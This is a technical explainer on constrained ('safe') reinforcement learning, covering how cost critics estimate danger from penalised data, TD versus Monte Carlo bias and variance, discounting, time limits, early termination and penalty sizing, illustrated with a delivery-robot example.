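# Estimating danger from penalised data: value functions and their biases in constrained reinforcement learning

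## Value functions, costs and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning (often called "safe" reinforcement learning) adds a second number, the cost, which is zero on an ordinary step and positive when the step does harm or breaks a safety rule. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost low. To do this, it needs to predict how much cost each action will bring, and it has to learn this from records of past steps, including those that did harm or broke a rule.

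A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent chooses each available action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs from a start onwards. A trajectory that runs to a natural end is an episode. The standard model assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process.

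To judge a situation, the agent adds up the rewards that should follow it. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The state value V is the expected discounted total from a state s onwards, and the action value Q is the same total with the first action a fixed in advance:

V_r(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

Q_r(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

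E is the average over all trajectories that π could produce, so both values depend on the policy. If the agent's later behaviour changes, the value of acting now changes too. Discounting by γ is equivalent to giving every step a probability 1 − γ of being the last, as Cheikhi and Russo (2023) explain in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. With γ = 0.99, a trajectory would last 100 steps on average.

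Replacing the reward r with the cost c in the same formulas gives V_c and Q_c, as *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes. A learned approximation of Q_c is a cost critic, which *Safety Modulation* (2025) calls a safety critic. That paper adds the critic's output to the cost the agent has already accumulated, which gives a running forecast of the whole episode's cost.

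### The constrained problem

Write J_r(π) and J_c(π) for the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy from the start of an episode. The task is then:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The designer chooses the limit d. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. *SGPC* (2026) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both still start from this formulation. Most algorithms handle the limit indirectly, using a multiplier λ to convert cost into lost reward. An unsafe step then carries a penalty, which is an amount subtracted from the agent's reward.

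The limit applies to an average. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) stresses that limiting an average is weaker than requiring safety at every step, and differs from capping the probability that anything goes wrong during a run.

### A delivery robot

In a small example, a robot has one parcel to deliver and chooses once whether to go fast or slow. A fall ends the episode with cost 1 and no reward.

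| Action | Probability of a fall | Reward if it arrives | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.02 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| Slow | 0.001 | 8 | 7.992 | 0.001 |

The expected reward for fast is 0.98 × 10, and for slow 0.999 × 8. Since a fall has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the probability of falling. There is only one step, so the discount has no effect.

Without a limit, the robot should always go fast. With d = 0.01, always going fast breaks the limit and always going slow leaves most of it unused. The best policy is to go fast on about 47% of deliveries, chosen at random, which uses up the limit exactly and earns about 8.85 on average. Such randomising is a general feature of constrained problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a two-state case in which a policy that randomises beats every policy that does not, and the right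 mixture depends on how often the agent starts in each state. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not randomise and stays best whatever those starting frequencies are. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if M constraints can be met at all, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises, and the robot, with one constraint, needs one extra action.

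The example also shows why errors in cost do more damage than errors in reward. Suppose the robot's reward estimates are all half what they should be, 4.9 for fast and 3.996 for slow. Fast is still ahead by the same proportion, and the robot behaves as before. If the cost estimates are half what they should be, fast appears to cost 0.01, which is within the limit, so the robot goes fast every time and falls twice as often as the designer allowed. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, whereas the algorithm compares the cost estimate with an absolute threshold. An estimate on the wrong side of d moves the multiplier in the wrong direction, which then shifts the policy the wrong way too.

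So the cost critic has to get the number right, and the number is usually small.

### Two ways to learn a value from data

The direct approach is to wait until the episode ends, add up the cost that followed each state and action, and average. This is Monte Carlo estimation. If G_c is the discounted cost that actually followed action a in state s, the update is:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[G_c − Q_c(s, a)]

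The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation moves the estimate.

Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After a single step the agent knows the cost c of that step and the next state s′, and it already has an estimate of what follows from there. It uses that estimate in place of the unseen remainder:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[c + γQ_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here a′ is the next action under the policy whose danger the critic is meant to predict. If the episode has ended, as after a fall, Q_c(s′, a′) is zero. The target is c + γQ_c(s′, a′), and because it contains an estimate, the method bootstraps. Reward and cost critics can share this rule. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains both on a target of this form, changing only whether the signal is reward or cost.

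Suppose the critic currently estimates the cost of turning into a certain corridor at 0.05. The robot turns in, nothing bad happens (c = 0), and it arrives at a spot where the critic predicts 0.30. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimate for turning in rises to 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.075, even though the robot did not fall. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares this to a driver who expected a 30-minute trip and is stuck in traffic after 25 minutes, with perhaps another 25 to go. The driver can decide that the first guess was too low before getting home. The drawback is that if 0.30 was wrong, the update carries part of that error into the estimate for turning in.

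Bias and variance are the standard terms for comparing the two methods. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number. If we collected the data afresh many times and applied the rule each time, the bias would be the gap between the average result and the true value, and the variance would measure how widely the results scatter. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a large value of either makes the estimates inaccurate.

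Monte Carlo estimates have no bias when the policy under study produced the data and the average counts only the first visit to each state in an episode. Their variance can be severe, particularly when the event that matters is rare. After 100 fast deliveries there is a 13% chance that the robot has not fallen once, in which case its estimate of the danger is exactly zero. After 1,000 slow deliveries the chance of a clean record is still 37%. To bring the typical error down to a tenth of the true value takes about 4,900 fast deliveries, or about 100,000 slow ones. The estimator is unbiased throughout, which is little comfort to someone who has a single log and finds no falls in it. (With one decision per episode, temporal-difference learning has nothing to bootstrap from and would do no better here.)

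On longer tasks, temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods differ in variance and bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a temporal-difference target varies less because it contains one random reward and one random transition, while a Monte Carlo return adds up a whole trajectory of them. However, the temporal-difference target inherits a bias from the current estimate, which shrinks as that estimate improves. For cost, the direction of the early bias is often predictable. A critic that starts at zero everywhere underestimates cost at first, and the cost of a fall must propagate back, one step at a time, to the decisions that led to it.

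A textbook example, adapted here to falls, shows the benefit of bootstrapping. A log contains eight deliveries that crossed a wet ramp. Seven started at the ramp, and two of those ended in a fall. The eighth started at a distant depot and crossed the ramp safely. Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning both estimate the danger at the ramp as 2/8, or 0.25, but their estimates for the depot differ. Monte Carlo gives 0, because the only delivery that started there had no fall. Temporal-difference learning gives 0.25, because the depot leads to the ramp. If the ramp is equally slippery for every delivery, the second estimate is clearly better.

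Cheikhi and Russo give the theory behind this. In their main example, visitors to a shop see one of 100 page designs, a few click through to a shared checkout page, and few of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates each design's sales from that design's visitors alone. Temporal-difference learning pools everyone who reached the checkout to estimate the sale rate there, then multiplies it by each design's click rate. Rare falls have the same structure as rare sales. In a simulation with 2,000 trajectories of 120 steps and five possible states at each step, the temporal-difference estimates had about a fifth of the mean squared error of the Monte Carlo ones. For the difference in value between two starting states, the error was as little as a hundredth of Monte Carlo's. The second result matters when a robot chooses between options, but checking a constraint also requires estimating the value itself.

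The gain disappears when different starts never lead to a common state, because there is nothing to pool. It also depends on the Markov property. If robots from the depot reach the ramp at higher speed and the recorded state omits speed, then 0.25 is the wrong figure for them, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) reports that when k states all lead into one, bootstrapping cuts the variance of their estimates by a factor of k, but any bias in the shared state's estimate can pass back to them. Large problems also require a neural network or some other approximation in place of a table of values. Cheikhi and Russo observe that the main theoretical guarantee for temporal-difference learning in that setting is convergence to an approximation with a *larger* mean squared error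 than the one Monte Carlo reaches. People mostly use temporal-difference learning anyway, since it tends to reach its answer sooner.

### Whose behaviour the records describe

A value function is defined for a particular policy, which may differ from the policy that generated the data. Data are on-policy when the policy being evaluated generated them, and off-policy when another policy did, such as an earlier version of the same agent. Most agents that learn off-policy store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so they learn from data generated by a mixture of their earlier policies.

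Suppose the robot went slow on nine out of ten deliveries last year. Its overall rate of falls was about 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029. A new policy that always goes fast has a base rate, the true share of unsafe outcomes under that policy, of 0.02. Using last year's overall rate to estimate the new policy's danger would therefore give a figure too low by a factor of nearly seven.

In this one-step task, averaging the fast deliveries separately fixes the problem, because the fraction of them that ended in a fall does not depend on how often the robot chose to go fast. On a longer route this is not enough, because Q_c(s, a) also includes the cost of everything the agent does after a, and the logged actions came from the *old* policy. A temporal-difference critic avoids this problem by taking a′ from the new policy instead of from the log. A Monte Carlo average cannot do that, so it needs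 importance weights to correct for the difference between the policies. Neither method helps if the old policy never tried the action.

Even when a′ comes from the new policy, that policy may favour states and actions that the log hardly covers, where the critic's estimates are unreliable. Wu and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason why most algorithms that adjust a multiplier during training have used only on-policy data. On-policy learning avoids the mismatch but needs far more samples, and in a dangerous setting every additional sample risks an accident. This makes it attractive to reuse old records, in which the falls are the most informative entries.

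People are also most tempted to treat penalised entries specially. Suppose the log holds 10,000 fast deliveries, of which 200 ended in a fall. If an engineer deletes those 200 as failed runs, the remaining log shows that going fast earns 10 and is never penalised. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) mentions a milder form of this problem in safe exploration, where an agent learns from safe trajectories and its learning is biased accordingly. That bias may be welcome in the policy, but it is a problem in the cost critic, because data without falls gives the critic no evidence of how likely they are.

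Another engineer might keep the falls and subtract a penalty from the reward each time one occurs. A third might oversample the falls when training the critic, since 200 in 10,000 is not much to learn from, and then use weights to correct for the oversampling. Each choice changes what the critic learns, but the true probability of falling when going fast is still 0.02. How should the designer handle the records of falls so that the critic estimates the danger correctly?

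## Choosing the number that stands for danger

The delivery robot's danger was easy to define because a fall ended the episode and so could happen only once. On longer tasks, a robot can brush against a shelf, carry on and brush against another. Its danger could then mean the expected number of contacts, the probability of at least one, the time until the first or the severity of the worst. A critic that learns one of these quantities can predict the others poorly, and the choice also determines which records of unsafe steps the critic can learn from.

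Take a robot that patrols a warehouse and has a 0.001 chance of touching a shelf at every step, whatever happened before. Each contact costs 1 and the patrol continues. Let N be the number of steps until the first violation (0 if the current step is one). Let h(s) measure how far a state is past the safety limit, so that it is positive when the robot breaks the rule and negative when there is room to spare. With γ = 0.99, the candidates are:

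| Quantity | Definition | Recursion | Patrol robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost, V_c | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] | c + γE[V_c(s′)] | 0.1 |
| Probability of any violation, φ | P(N is finite) | max{c, E[φ(s′)]} | 1 (0.63 within 1,000 steps) |
| Constraint decay function, F | E[γ^N] | c + (1 − c)γE[F(s′)] | 0.091 |
| Worst future constraint value, V_h | max of h(s₀), h(s₁), … | max{h(s), V_h(s′)} | depends on h |
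| Violation within H steps, P_H | P(N < H) | c + (1 − c)E[P_{H−1}(s′)], with P₀ = 0 | 0.049 for H = 50 |

### What each quantity leaves out

Expected cumulative cost is the usual choice because it is the quantity that the problem constrains. It reflects how often violations happen, and how severe they are if the cost varies with the harm, but not how they are spread across episodes. Suppose one policy has a single violation in 10 of every 100 episodes and another has ten violations in 1 of every 100. If each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, both have an expected cost of 0.1, but the first breaks the rule in ten times as many episodes.

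The probability of any violation separates those two policies, but it treats one scrape and a hundred collisions alike. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) derives a recursion for this probability in random environments. The probability is difficult to learn because the undiscounted recursion is generally not a contraction, so repeated updates need not shrink the gap between two different estimates. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) points this out for the equivalent probability of staying safe for ever. Suppose a robot is circling a safe loop. The recursion requires only that each state's probability equal the next one's, so a critic that gives 0.7 everywhere on the loop satisfies it just as well as one that gives the correct answer, 0, and no update will change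 the wrong estimate.

Multiplying the next state's value by γ removes the problem, since only 0 satisfies x = 0.99x. The result is the constraint decay function F, which is 1 at a violation and approaches 0 as the first violation recedes. The factor (1 − c) cuts off everything after that first violation. The update that Ganai and colleagues use in practice, max{c, γp(s′)}, has the same form because their c is either 0 or 1. One minus the discounted safety value of Li and colleagues is the same quantity. They prove that their value is exactly the probability of staying safe until the random ending that discounting represents, so F is the probability of a violation within a period of random length. F therefore combines likelihood and distance, and a value of 0.366 could mean a certain violation 100 steps away or a 36.6% chance of an immediate one.

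The worst future constraint value comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can avoid a forbidden region. It is attractive because it uses near misses. A robot that passes a shelf at 5 cm and one that passes at 50 cm both record zero cost, but their values of h differ, so a log with no violations can still contain information about danger. Using this measure requires being able to define and measure h.

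Ganai and colleagues object that an agent minimising this quantity can commit any number of violations smaller than the worst one, and that avoiding them does not change the estimate. When they replaced cumulative cost with the worst value in their own algorithm, the agent incurred very high costs. They add that the recursion does not carry over directly to random environments. Suppose h is 0 now and the worst value from the next state onwards is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The worst value over the whole trajectory is then +1 or 0, which averages 0.5. The recursion averages before taking the maximum, which gives 0. With costs of 0 or 1 the order makes no difference, so the any-violation recursion still holds.

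With a fixed horizon, estimating danger becomes ordinary classification. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, do this for a simulated four-legged robot. They label each recorded state 0 if a terminal event, such as a fall, occurs within the next H steps of the same run, and 1 otherwise. The critic learns to predict the probability that no such event occurs within H steps. A state just over H steps before a fall therefore gets the same label as one that never leads to a fall. In their tests, critics with longer horizons caught more slow-building failures, but were harder to train and sometimes over-cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

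They also weight each unsafe sample by γ_label^n, where n is the number of steps until the violation and γ_label is at most 1, on the grounds that an unsafe label is more reliable when the violation is close. This is a form of reweighting, and taken by itself it lowers the estimate. Consider a state from which 20% of runs end in a fall 20 steps later. With γ_label = 0.95, each unsafe sample has a weight of about 0.36, and the best-fitting prediction of danger is 0.36 × 0.2 / (0.36 × 0.2 + 0.8), or roughly 8%. (Drawing fixed shares of each batch from separate safe and unsafe buffers, as Ju and colleagues also do, shifts the figure again.)

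The choice matters less, at least in theory, if the designer will accept no violations. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that three conditions each hold in exactly the states from which the policy never violates the constraint: the cumulative cost is zero, the constraint decay function is zero, and the worst constraint value is at most zero. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that the safe region is the same whichever function the designer picks.

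A neural network, though, hardly ever outputs exactly zero. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that its error bound for the constraint decay function grows as violations become rarer. It also reports that approximation error made the critic positive almost everywhere, and therefore accepts any value up to 0.1 as safe. At γ = 0.99, a state certain to lead to a violation 230 steps later would pass. The paper justifies the threshold by assuming that any unsafe state leads to a violation within some maximum number of steps, so whether 0.1 is strict enough depends on that maximum.

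### How discounting shrinks distant harm

At γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away counts for 0.366 of an immediate one, and a violation 500 steps away for 0.0066. The patrol robot's constant cost of 0.001 per step gives a discounted total of 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. Without discounting, the expected number of contacts over a patrol of 1,000 steps is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

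The 0.1 is correct for what it measures, and multiplying it by 1 − γ recovers the rate of 0.001 per step, but reading it as "one patrol in ten" would be a mistake. Late harm is a worse problem because no simple conversion works. A policy that always has one collision, at step 500, has a discounted cost of 0.0066 at the start. This is far lower than the patrol robot's and easily satisfies a limit of d = 0.1. The estimate rises as the collision approaches, but by then the robot may have no safe action left.

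A larger γ helps. With γ = 0.999, the patrol robot's cumulative cost becomes 1 and its constraint decay value 0.50, much closer to the true figures for 1,000 steps. But learning is slower. The theory guarantees only that each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so a round might remove as little as a thousandth of it.

Another option is to correct the estimate afterwards. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. Discounting shrinks the estimated chance of *success*, which makes the agent too cautious. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time and always needs 200 steps, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives an estimate of only 0.9 × 0.99^200, or about 0.12. The paper's method learns the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number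 of steps to the goal, and divides the estimate by it. On FrozenLake, a small grid world, this brought the estimate closer to the true probability. Unlike the original estimate, however, the corrected one isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on that probability.

The same division would work for violations in principle, since E[γ^N] equals the probability of a violation times the average of γ^N over the runs that contain one. But the agent could learn that average only from runs with violations, and a fairly safe agent has few such runs.

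Another option is to convert the discounted value into a time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) at failure, then uses the resulting value to derive a lower bound on the expected number of steps to failure. The bound, in terms of the constraint decay function F, is E[N] ≥ ln F / ln γ. For the patrol robot this gives about 239 steps, while the true average is 999. The bound is conservative provided that the critic does not underestimate F.

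### Time limits that look like endings

Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere else. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing this with a real ending. The cost critic's target should have no future term after a fall that destroys the robot, but it should keep that term when a time limit interrupts a task that would otherwise continue, because further costs could still follow.

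Suppose the patrol robot trains in 50-step episodes and the software treats every timeout as a true ending. The value at the start of an episode is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^50), or about 0.04 instead of 0.1, even though the warehouse is just as dangerous. If the critic's input leaves out the time remaining and all states look alike, one target in fifty has no future term, and the estimate settles at about 0.034. To avoid this, the log has to mark timeouts and true endings differently and keep the state the robot had reached at each timeout.

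Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on reward critics, but the update has the same form for cost. When they handled timeouts properly, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. Where the deadline is part of the task, they recommend including the remaining time in the state. With that change, their hopping robot learned to dive forward at the last moment to gain distance, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A cost critic for that task would correctly give the dive a low cost, which would make the critic useless for a robot that has to keep walking.

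Methods that do not bootstrap have no estimate to fill in for the missing future. If H = 50 and the recording stops after 30 safe steps, the correct label for the first of those steps is unknown, which statisticians call right censoring. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which trains robots to reach goals using only a failure signal, counts such cases as survived and leaves a correction to future work. Counting unknown outcomes as safe biases the danger estimate downward. Discarding only the unknown cases biases it upward, because falls near the end of a recording stay in the data while the matching safe cases do not. Discarding every state within H steps of the time limit, whatever happened next, avoids both biases but wastes data.

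### Ending the episode at a violation

A designer can also stop an episode as soon as a violation occurs. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, replace the constrained problem with an ordinary one that stops when the accumulated cost exceeds the limit and then gives a low final reward. They prove that, for deterministic tasks, the two problems have the same best policy if this final reward is low enough. The agent also needs fewer samples, because it does not have to learn how to act in states it should never enter.

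Their proof is about the best policy, but ending the episode at the first violation does change the cost estimates. If every violation costs 1, the discounted cumulative cost becomes E[γ^N], so the critic learns the constraint decay function. For the patrol robot, this only lowers the estimate from 0.1 to 0.091. The difference is far larger when violations come in clusters. If a robot strays into a forbidden zone and needs ten steps to cross it, at a cost of 1 per step, the discounted cost from entry is about 9.6, but it is only 1 in records that stop at entry.

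Stopping the recording at the first violation therefore makes sense when a violation ends the task, or when the designer only wants to know whether one will occur. The recording should continue if the limit applies to the total number of violations, or if the robot will have to carry on after one. Stopping discards the part of the unsafe data that comes after the first violation.

Sun and colleagues call the main practical difficulty "limited state visitation". In a maze where reaching lava ends the episode, an agent moving at random sees only a small part of the map. They added a recurrent network to help the agent generalise, and the agent succeeded 10 times out of 10 on an easy maze and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the standard algorithm they built on, succeeded 2 times out of 10 on each.

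They also tried stopping at the first violation in tasks that allow some violations. In a car-navigation task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than letting the agent track its remaining allowance. However, they describe a case where this method must fail. An agent starts inside a ring of costly ground, with a budget that allows one crossing. If training stops at every crossing, the agent never learns how to behave outside the ring, and a cost critic would have no data from there either.

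Early endings can distort critics that compare possible futures as well as those that add up costs. The critic in *Arrive and Survive* learns which goals are reachable by comparing the states that came later in recorded runs. A failure removes all the later states from a run, and the critic cannot tell how much is missing by comparing the states that remain. This makes its estimates systematically too optimistic, and the paper corrects them by weighting for the lost portion.

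### When people label whole segments

So far, the cost of each step has been known. In many tasks, though, a person has to supply it, and labelling every step is slow. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, instead show an evaluator a segment of behaviour and ask for a single label, which is "unsafe" if the segment contains at least one unsafe step.

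Chirra and colleagues give every step the label of its segment. A more natural method would be to multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is safe and compare the product with the segment's label, but over a long segment the product collapses towards zero and training becomes unstable. Giving every step the same label introduces a bias, because safe steps are labelled unsafe when they share a segment with an unsafe one. Unsafe steps are still always labelled correctly, provided the evaluator makes no mistakes.

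With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe becomes the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. The algorithm assigns a cost of 1 when that share is below one half. If a harmless corridor appears in 100 segments and 60 of them contain a fall somewhere else, the corridor gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that the inferred cost of any policy exceeds its true cost by exactly the discounted number of visits it makes to safe steps that were wrongly given a cost of 1. Because the inferred cost is never too low, a policy that satisfies the limit under the inferred cost also satisfies it under the true one. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state. The bias is guaranteed to be zero only when each segment is a single step.

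Car Circle, a simulated driving task in which each segment was a whole episode, shows how overestimating danger can reduce returns. The method earned an average return of 9.37 over six runs, with violations on 0.54% of steps. A standard algorithm with access to the true costs earned 14.34 in its best run, with violations on 0.84%. Comparing an average with a best run exaggerates the gap, but the paper describes Car Circle as a case of strong overestimation. A script with access to the true costs supplied the feedback, so these results do not include human error.

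Long segments can also leave no safe examples to learn from. In a highway simulator, the untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels.

To offset the bias, they raise the cost limit from d to d + δ. In Car Circle, larger values of δ gave better results. The safety guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the bias, and nobody can calculate the bias in advance. Measuring it would require correct step-by-step labels, which labelling whole segments was meant to avoid.

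## Putting penalties in the reward or learning cost separately

When the log holds a reward and a cost for every step, the designer can combine them before or after the agent learns values. In the first design, a single critic learns from the penalised reward r − λc. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives PPOCost as an example, with a fixed coefficient in place of λ. In the second, a reward critic and a cost critic learn separately, and the algorithm combines their estimates only when it updates the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two critics as the usual arrangement in safe actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside the critics that evaluate it.

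With a fixed λ and a shared discount factor, the two designs agree exactly for any given policy, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

E[(r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + …] = Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

When values are stored in a table, even the learning updates match if both designs start from matching estimates and use the same samples, next actions and step size. With neural networks, the updates match only approximately because one network has to fit rewards and penalties together.

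### Where the two designs part

The first difference appears when λ changes during training. Suppose the robot's replay buffer contains a fall from when λ was 50, stored as a reward of −50, and a later fall stored as −200. A single critic then learns from two different penalties for the same accident. Storing r and c separately and computing r − λc each time a transition is sampled corrects the stored rewards, but the critic's estimates still reflect the old λ, and bootstrapping carries them into the new targets. Separate critics for reward and cost avoid this because they depend on λ only through the policy.

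A combined value also can't be compared with the limit d, because it doesn't separate reward from cost. A value of 5.8 could belong to a fast delivery at λ = 200, or to a perfectly safe action that earns 5.8. An agent can still learn λ while training on penalised rewards, as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proposed, but it needs a separate measurement of cost to do so.

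Finally, a single critic has to use the same discount factor for reward and cost. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, used γ = 0.99 for their own method, but when they tuned the discount factor of the safety critics in the methods they compared it with, they settled on 0.5 or 0.6. With a factor of 0.6, a fall ten steps away counts 0.006 times as much as an immediate one. With 0.99, it counts 0.90 times as much. A single critic can't use both factors, because the algorithm would have to multiply the next state's reward value by 0.99 and its cost value by 0.6, and it has stored only the difference between them.

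### What a penalty does to the robot's learning

For the delivery robot with a penalty of λ, going fast has value 9.8 − 0.02λ and going slow has value 7.992 − 0.001λ. Going slow becomes the preferred action when λ exceeds 1.808/0.019, or about 95.

| λ | Value of fast | Value of slow | Standard deviation of one fast return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 7.992 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 8.8 | 7.942 | 8.4 |
| 95 | 7.90 | 7.90 | 14.7 |
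| 200 | 5.8 | 7.792 | 29.4 |

At λ = 200 the robot should clearly go slow, but the penalty makes this harder to learn. A fast delivery returns either 10 or −200, so the standard deviation of the return is 210 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 29.4. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.5 takes 8 fast deliveries without the penalty and about 3,460 with it. After 100 fast deliveries, there is a 40% chance that the robot has fallen at most once. Its average return for going fast would then be at least 7.9, which is above the true value of going slow.

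Learning from one sample at a time makes the estimate swing. With a step size of 0.1, a single fall lowers a correct estimate of 5.8 to −14.8. If the robot keeps trying the fast option, 23 safe deliveries in a row raise the estimate above 7.792, and the robot prefers the dangerous action again until its next fall.

Separate critics keep this noise out of the reward critic and let the designer give the cost critic its own step size or way of sampling the data. They don't remove the noise, because the cost critic's error is small in its own units but the policy update multiplies it by 200.

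Penalties that switch on abruptly also make the value function harder to fit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses a method that tracks the accumulated cost and applies all of it as a penalty at the step where the total crosses the limit. Two nearly identical states on either side of the limit then have very different rewards, and the value function has to fit that jump.

### How large a penalty has to be

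Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient size for deterministic tasks. They treat an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step for ever, which amounts to a total of −C/(1 − γ). They also assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. Every safe action then has a higher value than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest possible rewards for a step. The argument compares two extremes. The best unsafe course earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on, while the worst safe course earns r_min for ever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.106 if H = 10, 1.73 if H = 100 and about 151 if H = 500. The penalty has to grow because discounting shrinks distant harm.

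The paper's appendix sketches an extension to random environments. An action counts as dangerous if even the best later behaviour leads to a violation with probability at least p, and the violation then comes within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but the paper also notes that q cannot exceed p, so the sketch doesn't yield a usable penalty. The difficulty is real, because when one action's risk is just under the threshold and another's is just over it, an ordinary difference in reward can outweigh almost any penalty.

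Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, put this difficulty into the formula itself. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy a safe one, where "safe" means having the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. They call the answer the Minmax penalty. The reward on entering an unsafe state must be lower than

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/K}

D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy. K (written C in the paper) measures how much the agent's choices can change the probability of a safe ending. The proof assumes that there is no discounting, that policies always reach an ending eventually, and that unsafe states end the episode.

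For the robot, D = 1 and K = 0.999 − 0.98 = 0.019. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the formula gives −10/0.019, or about −526, although the robot actually switches at a penalty of 95. The bound is stricter because it must hold for any rewards in that range, including 10 for going fast and 0 for going slow. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any milder penalty leaves the best policy unsafe. This does not hold for some reward functions, since the robot already prefers to go slow at λ = 200, so the bound is better read as a worst-case guarantee.

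An agent can't calculate D or K without knowing its environment, so the practical algorithm sets K to 1 and uses the gap between the lowest and highest values seen so far. When accidents lower the value estimates, the penalty grows.

If the designer wants no violations, a penalty can approximate the constrained problem as closely as desired. Massiani et al. (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove this for a setting where the agent is also rewarded for varying its choices. A limit above zero is harder to reproduce with a penalty. The delivery robot always goes fast when λ is below 95 and always goes slow when λ is above 95, so no fixed λ makes it choose the best policy for d = 0.01, which is to go fast on 47% of deliveries. At the exact switching point, it is indifferent between all mixtures of fast and slow. Paternain and colleagues show that, with a rich enough class of policies,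 penalty weights and constraints give the same trade-offs between reward and safety, but they warn that no simple rule connects a weight to the level of safety it produces.

### Penalties that are too small or too large

A penalty that is too small can be hard to spot from the learning curve, because the penalised return rises and settles as it would in a successful run. The violation rate, however, levels off above zero. If violations end the episode, short episodes are another sign. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and 5 in a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents trained with small penalties ended their episodes early in the lava, and those trained with large penalties took longer to converge.

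When the penalty is too large, violations become rare but the reward does not improve. Suppose the delivery robot can also refuse a job for a reward of zero. At λ = 2,000, going slow is still worth 5.99, so the robot should accept. But there is about a 10% chance that it falls at least once in its first 100 slow deliveries, which would bring its average to −12 or lower. The robot would then refuse every job and collect no more data to correct the estimate. Paternain and colleagues describe such policies as safe because they do not achieve the goal.

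Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off when they fixed C by hand in simulated walking tasks: larger values gave substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward. Their full algorithm sets C from the bound, using the rewards observed so far, and trains partly on short runs generated by a learned model of the environment. It matched or beat the returns of several methods with separate safety critics, with far fewer violations. Those methods had no such model, so this is weak evidence about where to put the penalty. A better comparison is with the same model-based algorithm at C = 0, which learned about as quickly but violated the rules more often.

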